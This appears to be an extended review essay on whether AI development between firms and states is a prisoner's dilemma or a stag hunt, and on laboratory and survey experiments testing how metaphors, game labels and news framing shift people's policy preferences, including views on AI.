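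A story can still matter in the prisoner's dilemma if it changes the payoffs, which depend on what the players believe they stand to win or lose. An official who comes to agree with Trump that "whoever wins AI wins" will place a higher value on being ahead alone. If that value rises from 2 to more than 3, a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections will no longer be enough. Fear of a shared disaster can lower that value or persuade legislators to pass a penalty. Experiments can test whether a word such as "race" changes people's expectations enough to matter.

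### Early models of cooperation between AI developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield of OpenAI, already contained the idea that beliefs can cause a race. It asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, although they too gain from reaching the market early. The most plausible answer, it suggested, was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. It argued that these pressures would probably be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on other people.

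They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust (q above), a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that exploits a careful rival, and a large loss if nobody cooperates. In the stag hunt above, a developer needs a q of one half to cooperate. Raising the 3 to 4, raising the 0 to a half, lowering the 2 to 1 or lowering the 1 to a half would each reduce that threshold to one third.

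Askell and colleagues noted that any solution to a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not vice versa. They also recommended correcting false beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do, but gave no case in which this had changed a company's behaviour. They warned that their own simplifying assumption that companies care only about profit could be self-fulfilling. They also assumed that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage; developers have less reason to hurry where latecomers do as well as pioneers.

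*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), first posted in 2020, models when researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. By then one survey had counted 84 such documents, and there was little sign that they affected practice. The model sorts 100 researchers at random into groups of up to 20. Each researcher either gives up something to follow a guideline or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow it, the effort fails and everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have. Researchers then compare results in pairs and tend to copy whoever did better, though they occasionally change their behavior at random.

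For example, suppose each member of the group loses 0.1 by following the guideline and an average of 0.5 if the group fails. A researcher's cooperation helps only when it tips the group from failure to success, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of tipping the group is above 20%. If at least half the group must cooperate and each of the other members has a 50% chance of doing so, that chance is 37.5% in a group of 5 and about 17.6% in a group of 20. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile in the small group but not in the large one.

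In the simulations too, cooperation did better when groups were smaller, when cooperating meant giving up less, and when perceived risk (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) was higher. Universal cooperation was rare. Under some settings everyone defected, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while under others the population could settle on either general defection or a mixture that included many cooperators.

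LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that guidelines should be easy to comply with, make few demands at once and begin with small groups that people join voluntarily. They applied this to the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting for 193 member states, and suggested that UNESCO set out a framework and let each state fill in the details.

This advice suits risks confined to one group better than disasters that cross borders. The model assumes that a group's failure harms only its own members, but in a cross-border disaster, one reckless laboratory could harm a dozen small groups of careful ones. The title is also a little misleading, because the researchers in the model contribute to a public good rather than use up a shared resource.

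LaCroix and Mohseni also suggested that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because perceived risk makes people cooperate. That follows from their model, which includes no penalty for losing credibility. It also assumes that people fear the failure of cooperation. Someone who mainly fears that a rival will get the technology first may hear the same warning as a reason to hurry.

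De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, tried to organize this literature with a typology. According to de Neufville's (2021) summary of the same title, the typology first separates cases where individual and group interests mostly agree, as when companies want a common platform, from cases where they conflict, as they can in a race. It then distinguishes cases by whether an owner can exclude others from the good in question, whether using the good uses it up, and whether success depends on one actor or many. De Neufville and Baum reviewed government regulation, private markets and self-organization as solutions, and expected no single one to suit every case.

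They did not regard every AI race as dangerous. A race may bring useful systems sooner, but it becomes dangerous when the desire to win conflicts with the general interest in safety. Policymakers can use their typology to work out what they need to know about a competition before choosing a remedy. However, these early papers did not measure any developer's payoffs, so they could not establish which game the industry was playing.

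### Which game newer models find

Later writers have often settled that question by assumption. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But a company deciding how fast to build its next model is also deciding whether to adopt safe practices, so the same decision could be treated as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister describes building autonomous weapons while a rival state holds back as "my best outcome". That phrase makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma before the minister has weighed any drawbacks.

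The most pessimistic of the newer models is in Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. The paper defines a "structural tragedy" by five conditions:

- Several actors decide independently.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
- Seeking an advantage is dominant.
- Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint.
- Nobody can enforce an agreement.

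Dasdan finds all five in the development of transformative AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence. On an index of severity, AI governance scores 3,981, while climate change and nuclear security score 1,000 each. These scores depend on ratings from low to extreme that Dasdan assigned and converted into powers of ten, a choice Dasdan calls somewhat arbitrary.

The case that Fast is the dominant strategy is weaker than the score suggests. Dasdan argues that even the likely winner would prefer general restraint, because a hasty winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, giving winning a negative expected value. But if winning is worth less than restraint, a developer should not race against a careful rival, so Fast is no longer dominant and the game is a stag hunt or a harmony game. Fast can be dominant while the likely winner still prefers general restraint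 if the danger comes mainly from close races, because a developer far ahead would have time to test its system. Dasdan would then need evidence that a lone racer is fairly safe.

Bank runs, one of Dasdan's own examples, show the same difficulty. A depositor gains by withdrawing if others are likely to withdraw, but otherwise has no reason to. This makes a bank run closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. It also helps explain why deposit insurance works, since depositors who know their money is safe have less reason to worry about whether others will withdraw.

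*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main reason given for racing to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task, is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The paper replies that a rival who believed this might attack the data centres before the project was complete. A system able to defeat any army would also endanger its own makers if they lost control of it, and would give whoever controlled it extreme power at home. These dangers lower the payoff of 5 in the two-developer game. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and would race only if they expected others to.

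*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the case for racing wrongly assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Both papers' arguments depend on leaders taking the dangers seriously, because a president who thinks AI will be easy to control would still see a high payoff in racing.

Even in a stag hunt, the players need some way to check what the others are doing. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, which would make inspections feasible. Dasdan thinks that civilian and military AI are inseparable and that developers can hide training runs, but allows that controls on computing power might make some verification possible. This disagreement matters as much for policy as the one about payoffs, because if nobody can verify restraint, even states that would prefer to stop together have little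 reason to trust each other.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the game vary with the circumstances. Two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and above all how bad the states think losing control would be. The model produces four "worlds":

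| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause out of self-interest |
| Preemption | Both race, especially when they are almost level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it |

Roussel and colleagues argue that open letters and opinion polls show that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move states towards a pause. But public opinion is only indirect evidence of what heads of government believe. Two of the seven authors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. The Subversion world is a problem for campaigners, because a warning that both states believe may stop only the one that is ahead.

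People who discuss a pause by one country alone make different assumptions about the game. In the comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), Carl Shulman argued that a pause by the United States alone would narrow its lead and leave less time for safety work when it mattered most. He preferred an agreement between states. Another commenter, Larks, answered that a rival with less reason to hurry might also pause, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman's worry is well founded if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a visible pause may be enough to change the rival's expectations.

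*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the model in which narratives could matter most. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their AI capabilities while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they keep pace with safety, they avoid this risk, but their profits grow more slowly.

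Let d be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race, g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and λ the constant yearly risk of disaster that would make racing as attractive as it is under the actual risk. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, both prefer pacing when λ is greater than (1 − g)d, the extra growth from racing. For example, if profits grow by 10% a year in a race and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, both firms prefer pacing when λ exceeds 5% a year.

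Fudenberg and Koh look mainly at strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the state of safety research. They find that when the risk is low, racing is stable but pacing, or lasting joint restraint, is not. The reverse is true when the risk is high. In between, both are stable, so identical firms with identical technology could do either, and their expectations of each other can decide which, as in the stag hunt. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but does not remove the possibility of a race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

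Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would reduce this problem if the evaluators told competitors what they found. Like the other models, this one does not establish how large the real risk is, so it cannot show which of the three ranges today's companies fall in.

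### What the developers share, and who suffers

The commons story requires a resource that users can exhaust. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that AI capability is not such a resource. Overfishing shrinks the catch, which lowers the reward for continuing, and everyone can see the damage. A lead in AI may instead grow with use, and outsiders may not see what has gone wrong inside a company. The post concludes that the AI race could remain a prisoner's dilemma for as long as developers believe they can win it, even if they are wrong, but that evidence of failures in controlling AI could turn it into a stag hunt.

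The margin by which safety work is ahead of capability is a better candidate for the shared resource. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing uses up this margin and safety research restores it, much as grass grows back on a pasture. But every animal on a pasture adds to the damage, whereas in the model the damage depends only on the more advanced firm, so a company that stays well behind the leader adds no risk. If the real industry works this way, an agreement among the few most advanced developers could prevent most of the damage, as long as it also covered others when they caught up.

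The models also differ on who suffers when a developer cuts corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) puts the risk on the developer that takes it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reuses the game, credits it to Domingos and Han, and describes its rules. In each round, two companies simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. They play at least five rounds, and the race then has a one in five chance of ending after each round.

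In a single round, a company earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other company does. Two unsafe companies earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each, so the round is a deadlock in which neither company has a reason to want mutual restraint. Over the whole race, though, each unsafe choice adds to the company's own risk of losing everything. Two companies that are always safe earn 59 each on average. Two that are always unsafe earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss, so they do worse once the risk is above about 13%. Someone who counts only the next release can therefore see a deadlock where someone who counts the final risk sees a social dilemma.

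| Model | What cutting corners endangers | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardin's pasture | The grass | All the herders, including the one who adds an animal |
| LaCroix and Mohseni | The group's wealth | Everyone in a group where too few cooperate |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | The company's own earnings | Only the company that took the risk |
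| Fudenberg and Koh | Future profits | Both firms, whichever of them is ahead |

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Sharpe's post, argued that AI is not a tragedy of the commons, because racers bear the risk themselves. A factory can dump waste in a river and leave the harm to others, but a company that causes human extinction kills its own founders and investors. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would also be widely shared. Each company should therefore weigh the risks and benefits much as society would. On this view, companies move at different speeds because they disagree about how large those risks and benefits are.

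Barnett is right that this differs from pollution, but a prisoner's dilemma can arise even when racers bear the harm in full. Suppose that each fast developer adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, which both developers count as a loss of 100. Each decision to go fast then gives both of them an expected loss of 1. Suppose also that a fast developer takes business worth 1.5 from a careful rival. If only one goes fast, it ends up with 0.5 and its rival with −2.5. If both go fast, neither takes business from the other and each ends up with −2. Each developer therefore does better by going fast, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful and ended up with 0.

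Hardin's herders have the same problem, since they also live off the grass they are destroying. The dilemma arises because racers gain at each other's expense and ignore the harm they do to the rival. If the business were worth only 0.8, Careful would be the dominant strategy, so Barnett's argument works when the prize for being ahead is small enough. It also works when the shared benefits are large. If each fast developer brought both developers gains worth 1.2, a slowdown by both would leave them worse off than racing together.

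Barnett supported the argument with a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a social planner weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. This planner decides for everyone and has no rivals, so the model can help find the best pace but cannot show that competing companies would choose it. Those companies may also ignore the risk to people who have no share in the profits but would die in the same disaster.

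In September 2026 Amodei asked for limits on all developers, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead other AI companies, soon voiced support. Companies content with the present pace would have no reason to ask for such limits. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt could well call for them while continuing to race, but so could established companies that wanted rules to hold back newer ones, as Sacks alleged. A company's support for a binding limit that would clearly hurt it would be stronger evidence that private and collective interests diverge.

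## Laboratory experiments on metaphors and labels

Researchers can test whether a word changes people's decisions by randomly assigning them to read one of two descriptions of the same facts, then comparing the two groups' choices. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the wording. Psychologists have used this method to study how metaphors affect opinions about policy, and psychologists and economists have used it to study whether people cooperate more in a game with a friendlier name.

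### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, and social reform, such as better schools or less poverty.

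Enforcement made up 74% of the answers in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. The metaphor made a difference of 18 percentage points, but most answers in both groups favoured enforcement. In a second experiment, with 253 American adults, the two reports differed by a single word, and the result was almost the same, at 71% and 54%.

Whether the metaphor changed what the majority wanted depends on how the answers are classified. Almost a third of the answers in the second experiment proposed only more police, which could mean arresting criminals or preventing crime by being visible. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also asked what the police were for, and they used the replies to reclassify these answers. Support for enforcement then fell to 59% in the beast group and 37% in the virus group, so the two majorities disagreed. In another experiment, participants chose one topic to investigate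 before giving advice. Most people in both groups chose schools or the economy, while 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose the police or prisons.

The metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. It also had no effect when participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by guiding how people interpret the information that follows. If they are right, a metaphor should have less influence on people who have already made sense of an issue.

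Only 3% of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, then asked 939 people to choose from a list of policies. Enforcement was the first choice of 42% of the beast group and 31% of the virus group. In the two experiments that tested memory, participants who had forgotten the metaphor were as likely to choose a policy that matched it as those who remembered it. An official could therefore sincerely but wrongly deny that a metaphor influenced a decision.

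The list of policies offered may have affected participants' choices more than the metaphor did. The overall share choosing enforcement ranged from 19% to 76% across the three experiments, partly because two experiments offered an extra option, a neighbourhood watch, that the researchers counted as enforcement.

### A null result and a disputed option

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) objected that the crime experiments had no plain description for comparison and no record of what people thought before reading. The report also contained other metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", which could have reinforced either the beast or the virus metaphor. They therefore added a version that called crime a "problem" and another set of texts without the extra metaphors. In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's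 preferences before and after reading.

The metaphor had no significant effect in any of the four experiments, the largest of which included 1,026 Americans. In that experiment, 52% of the beast group, 56% of the problem group and 58% of the virus group ranked an enforcement policy first after reading the original text. On a scale from 0 to 2, support for enforcement rose after participants read about crime, from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans, whichever word they read. The subject of the crime report seems to have affected people's views more than the metaphor did, although participants answered the same question twice within a few minutes and may have thought the researchers expected a change.

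Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see the neighbourhood watch as closer to reform. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), 35 people in their earlier work had rated it 59 on average, while 242 people rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with data from a new one of their own. When they counted the watch as enforcement, as in the earlier work, the virus metaphor appeared to make people favour enforcement more than the beast metaphor did, the opposite of the original finding. When they counted it as reform, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement.

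This is weak support for the original claim. If the metaphor had no effect, groups of this size would still show a gap that large about one time in six. The gap reached statistical significance in a regression that allowed the effect to differ between men and women. As usually read, that regression's estimates imply that the metaphor affected women but had almost no effect on men. The reclassification also came after the null result, though the new ratings are an independent reason for it.

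A cleaner test in the same paper left out the neighborhood watch option and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and better education. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. Comparing these two figures directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The gap between parties was much larger, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols. The researchers had stressed in 2011 that their metaphors divided people more than party did, but in 2015 they put the effect of metaphor at 5 to 7 percentage points and that of party at 10 to 20.

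Together, the crime studies suggest that a single metaphor can shift some people's policy preferences, but not reliably, and by less than the first experiments indicated.

The two teams also disagree about whether a neutral description exists. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people how serious each word made crime sound, on a scale up to 100. "Beast" scored 80, "virus" 78 and "problem" only 58. Comparing a metaphor with "problem" therefore mixes the effect of the metaphor with the effect of a milder word. Descriptions of AI raise the same difficulty, because "competition" and "development" also carry assumptions. An experiment could show that "race" and "shared danger" lead people to favor different policies without showing which of them changed what people would otherwise have thought.

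### The average effect of political metaphors

Between 2000 and 2017, researchers published at least 91 experiments that compared metaphorical and non-metaphorical descriptions of crime and other political issues, with 34,783 participants in all. On average, the metaphor moved people 0.11 standard deviations towards the position it implied. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the metaphor would be closer to that position about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect.

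The average combines two kinds of experiment. In 55 of them, researchers changed only words, for example by writing that countries in the euro crisis were "under fire", and the average effect was 0.04, close to zero. In the other 36, the whole text followed a metaphorical idea, often without metaphorical words. For example, an article can treat an election as a game by reporting only who is ahead in the polls. These experiments had an average effect of 0.22, but only 0.11 for topics in science and education.

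The AI race narrative can appear in the word "race" or in the content of the coverage. A newspaper that reports how many months China is behind the United States presents AI as a race even if it never uses the word. The experiments suggest that such coverage affects readers more than the word does. But articles that follow different ideas also contain different information, so some of the larger effect may come from that information rather than from the metaphor.

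Changes in wording affected what people believed to be true (0.27) more than their attitudes, including the policies they supported (0.03). They had no reliable effect on what people intended to do, and none of the 91 experiments measured actual political behaviour.

The true averages may be even smaller. Small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, a pattern that arises when small studies that find little or no effect stay unpublished. The average was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though this difference could be due to chance. However, a standard correction for missing studies left the overall average at 0.11, and the pattern of p-values showed no sign that researchers had tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

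Experiments may also test milder metaphors than politicians use. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies and compared experiments with analyses of real political language. The metaphors in the real language were typically more negative and more extreme than those in the experiments. A scholar who concludes from wartime speeches that metaphors are powerful and a psychologist who finds a small effect from changing one word in a crime report could therefore both be right.

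New metaphors may persuade more than familiar ones. Steen and colleagues point to research suggesting that metaphors are more persuasive when people notice them as metaphors, which is easier when they are new. This fits poorly with the finding that people who had forgotten the beast or virus metaphor were influenced by it just as much, but none of the crime experiments compared a new metaphor with a familiar one. If novelty does help, "race" has probably lost much of its persuasive power through overuse, and an unusual image such as the Trojan horse race would be more likely to change minds.

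### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Experiments with games show what people do when their own money is at stake. Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma, with identical rules and payoffs, called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. Their 2004 paper reported a cooperation rate 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, in a sample of 48, according to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). In an earlier version, players of the Community Game cooperated more than twice as often as players of the Wall Street Game. People who used players' reputations to predict their behavior could not tell who would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

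Later results have been mixed:

| Names compared | Players per game | Participants | Difference in cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community and Wall Street (2004) | 2 | 48 | +34.6 |
| Community and Stock Market (2012) | 2 | 448 | +18.5 |
| Community and Stock Exchange (2020) | 2 | 204 | +10.7 |
| Community and Banker (2015) | 2 | 52 | −8.9 |
| Teamwork and Paying Taxes (2014) | 4 | 528 | +8.7 |
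| Community and Stock Exchange (2009) | 4 | 93 | −0.5 |

A plus sign means people cooperated more under the first name. The four-player games were public goods games, where each player decides how much money to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. Names had less effect in these games, and even the 8.7-point difference was not statistically significant. The largest effect, 34.6 points, comes from the smallest sample, which is a reason to trust the 18.5-point figure more. An 18.5-point difference is still large compared with the effect of metaphors on policy opinions.

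*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports an experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who could each put up to 20 points into a common pot. In a single round, the game's name made no significant difference to how much they gave. The same people then played ten more rounds in changing groups of four. Contributions started at similar levels, but over the ten rounds they averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game, 8.3 in a game without a special name and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game.

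The gap came mainly from people whom an earlier test had classed as prosocial, meaning they cared about other players' earnings. In the Community Game, they gave 76% of their points in the first round and 67% in the last. In the Wall Street Game, their giving fell from 49% to 29%. However, only two sessions of about 24 people used each name, and participants reacted to one another as they played, so a few unusually generous or selfish players could account for part of the difference.

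### Whether names change wishes or expectations

A game's name might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect others to cooperate. Ellingsen and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in their 2012 experiment with 448 participants. When both players chose at the same time, they cooperated more in the Community Game than in the Stock Market Game. The difference disappeared when the second player saw the first player's move before responding, and also when only one of the two players controlled their own choice.

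The word "community" had this effect only when each player had to guess what another person would freely do. If it made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in all three versions. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that such names are coordination devices, which help people settle on the same behaviour. The explanation requires that many players are willing to cooperate with a cooperator but do not want to be exploited. For these players, a game whose money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates. A name can push their confidence in the other player above or below the level at which cooperating is worthwhile.

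Two other findings support this. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator…* (2020) found that framing changed behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, where one person divides money with a passive recipient and so has no one else's choice to predict. In Zurich, the name of the game had little effect on the test of how much people cared about others' earnings.

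The Zurich results also complicate the explanation. Before the ten rounds began, players of the Community Game and the Wall Street Game expected nearly the same of each other, 11.0 and 11.2 points. Their expectations diverged only later, averaging 11.9 and 9.0 over the whole game. The name may have affected how players reacted to what they saw, for instance by making prosocial players slower to give up after a disappointing round.

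The distinction between wishes and expectations matters for an AI race. Changing a government's goals probably takes a lot of persuasion, but in a stag hunt a story can undermine cooperation just by raising doubts about what a rival is doing in secret. One early experiment comes closer to diplomacy than the others. According to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eiser and Bhavnani found in 1974 that people cooperated more when told that a game represented "international negotiations" than when told it represented "economic bargaining".

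If stories influence governments by changing what they expect rivals to do, inspections should weaken that influence. In the 2012 experiment, the game's name stopped mattering once the second player could see what the first had done. Similarly, a government that could check whether a rival had paused would have less need to rely on anyone's description of the contest. Inspections would not reduce the influence of stories if they worked by changing what governments want.

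### How far the results carry over to governments

Participants in the 2011 crime experiments that ran online read the metaphor once, during a task that took five or six minutes, whereas officials hear about an AI race for years. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that repetition and supporting information could make the effect larger outside the laboratory, and the gap that opened over ten rounds in Zurich is consistent with this. But the crime experiments measured opinions straight after reading, so they cannot show whether a single metaphor's effect lasts until the next day.

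Each participant read only one metaphor before choosing a policy, whereas officials also hear the opposing story. In a separate task, Thibodeau and Boroditsky showed 226 people both metaphors and asked which policy the supporters of each would prefer. As expected, over half matched the beast with enforcement and the virus with reform. People who can see which policy each metaphor favors may be harder to sway, but the task did not ask them which policy they would choose themselves.

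The renamed games have a related weakness. All players in a session saw the same name and could assume that the others had seen it too, which is why the name could help them coordinate. The American and Chinese governments have no organiser to give them a shared description of their situation. An American speech about shared danger may do little to reassure Chinese officials if they also hear other Americans promising to win the AI race.

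Most participants were students or people who do small tasks online, with no special knowledge of the subject. Expertise or firm opinions might make officials harder to sway with metaphors. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled five experiments, the metaphors swayed Democrats and independents but had no consistent effect on Republicans, who may have had more settled views on crime. A security adviser who has distrusted China for twenty years may be equally hard to sway with a new metaphor, but could still respond to a story that makes a rival's next step look more threatening.

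The participants' choices affected nobody outside the laboratory. The crime policies were for a fictional city, and players in the games risked only small sums of their own and each other's money. A minister who wrongly trusts a rival puts a whole population at risk, and may therefore demand much more evidence than a friendly name before showing restraint.

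## Survey experiments and polls about AI

Survey experiments test messages about AI on members of the public, using the same random assignment as the experiments on crime and renamed games. Ordinary polls don't use random assignment, but comparing them can still suggest how much answers depend on the wording of the question, although polls usually differ in date and sample too.

### Warnings about an arms race

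Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the experiment that comes closest to the dispute over racing. They published it in January 2019 as part of a survey for GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and matched them down to a representative sample of 2,000, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*.

According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all of them first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group then went straight to the questions. Everyone else read one of three short news articles:

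- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The arms race article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

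Respondents then considered two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly supported both military investment and cooperation. Only the arms race article changed their answers, by lowering support for military investment. None of the articles had a clear effect on support for cooperation.

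GovAI reports that support for military investment fell by 27%, but does not specify the unit. The figure may be 0.27 points on the five-point scale that the survey used for other questions about support for AI, in which case the article lowered the average answer by about 7% of the scale's range. A fall of 27 percentage points in the share of people in favour is unlikely, because GovAI's *Executive summary* describes the same result as a slight decrease.

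It is also unclear why this article worked. The common humanity article contained the same warning about war and had no detectable effect, so the warning alone cannot explain the difference. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the result may be due to chance. Three articles and two policies give six comparisons. If no article had any effect, the chance of at least one statistically significant result could be as high as about one in four.

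A larger limitation of the experiment as a test of the AI race narrative is that everyone, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe could therefore compare reactions to a race, but could not measure the effect of first hearing about one. The nationalist article may have failed because the opening prompt had already made its main point. A 2018 Brookings Institution poll by Darrell West, which GovAI cites, hints that the first mention matters. According to its title, support for AI in warfare "rises if adversaries are developing it".

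Many respondents did not see military investment and cooperation as alternatives. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, with a correlation of −0.05. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.12 among readers of the arms race article, which was the strongest in any group but still weak. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning the public about an arms race needs to explain that building up military AI makes cooperation with China less likely.

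### A sentence, an article and a change of wording

Other experiments compare hopeful descriptions of AI with alarming ones, without mentioning China. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used one-sentence messages in a nationally representative online survey. The "social progress" message said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while the "Pandora's box" message said that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

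Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read a hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read an alarming one, and 58% among those who read neither. Some people also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots, or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences.

A gap of four percentage points is small given that one message mentioned the end of humanity, but a single sentence beginning "Some say" gives readers little reason to change their minds. In May 2024, researchers tested mock news articles of about 400 words on a national sample of Americans. One article described how AI could improve health care, work, public safety and education. The other described harms in the same areas, such as more surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. The analysis included 829 readers of the first article, 877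 readers of the second and a control group of 1,330 who read only a definition of AI.

The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from that of the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Opinion | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a good effect on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI development should continue | +0.24 | −0.67 |
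| Federal regulation of AI is important | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The article on risks had the larger effect on every opinion in the table. It reduced support for AI development about three times as much as it increased support for regulation. When people become more worried about a technology, their support for new rules does not necessarily rise as much, perhaps because many already wanted rules.

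The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read and so was not filtered this way. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested in the subject than the control group, which could account for some of the differences. Comparing the two groups of readers avoids most of this problem, and they differed by 0.91 points on whether AI development should continue.

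These articles also made different claims about what AI does, so a reader who turned against AI may have been persuaded by learning of a new danger rather than by the choice of words. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, separated these effects by changing the language but not the content.

The researchers took published articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. They edited each set into two versions of seven or eight pages. One version used anthropomorphic language, which attributes human qualities to machines. For example, it said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Between January and May 2026, Americans recruited online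 answered questions about AI, read one of the packets and answered questions again. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 718 remained in these four groups.

Hou and colleagues found little evidence that anthropomorphic language leads people to overestimate AI or to blame the machine for its makers' mistakes, as critics fear. They measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Similarly, in a smaller test, GovAI had found that referring to "AI", "robots" or both made no significant difference to how strongly people agreed that the technology needed careful management.

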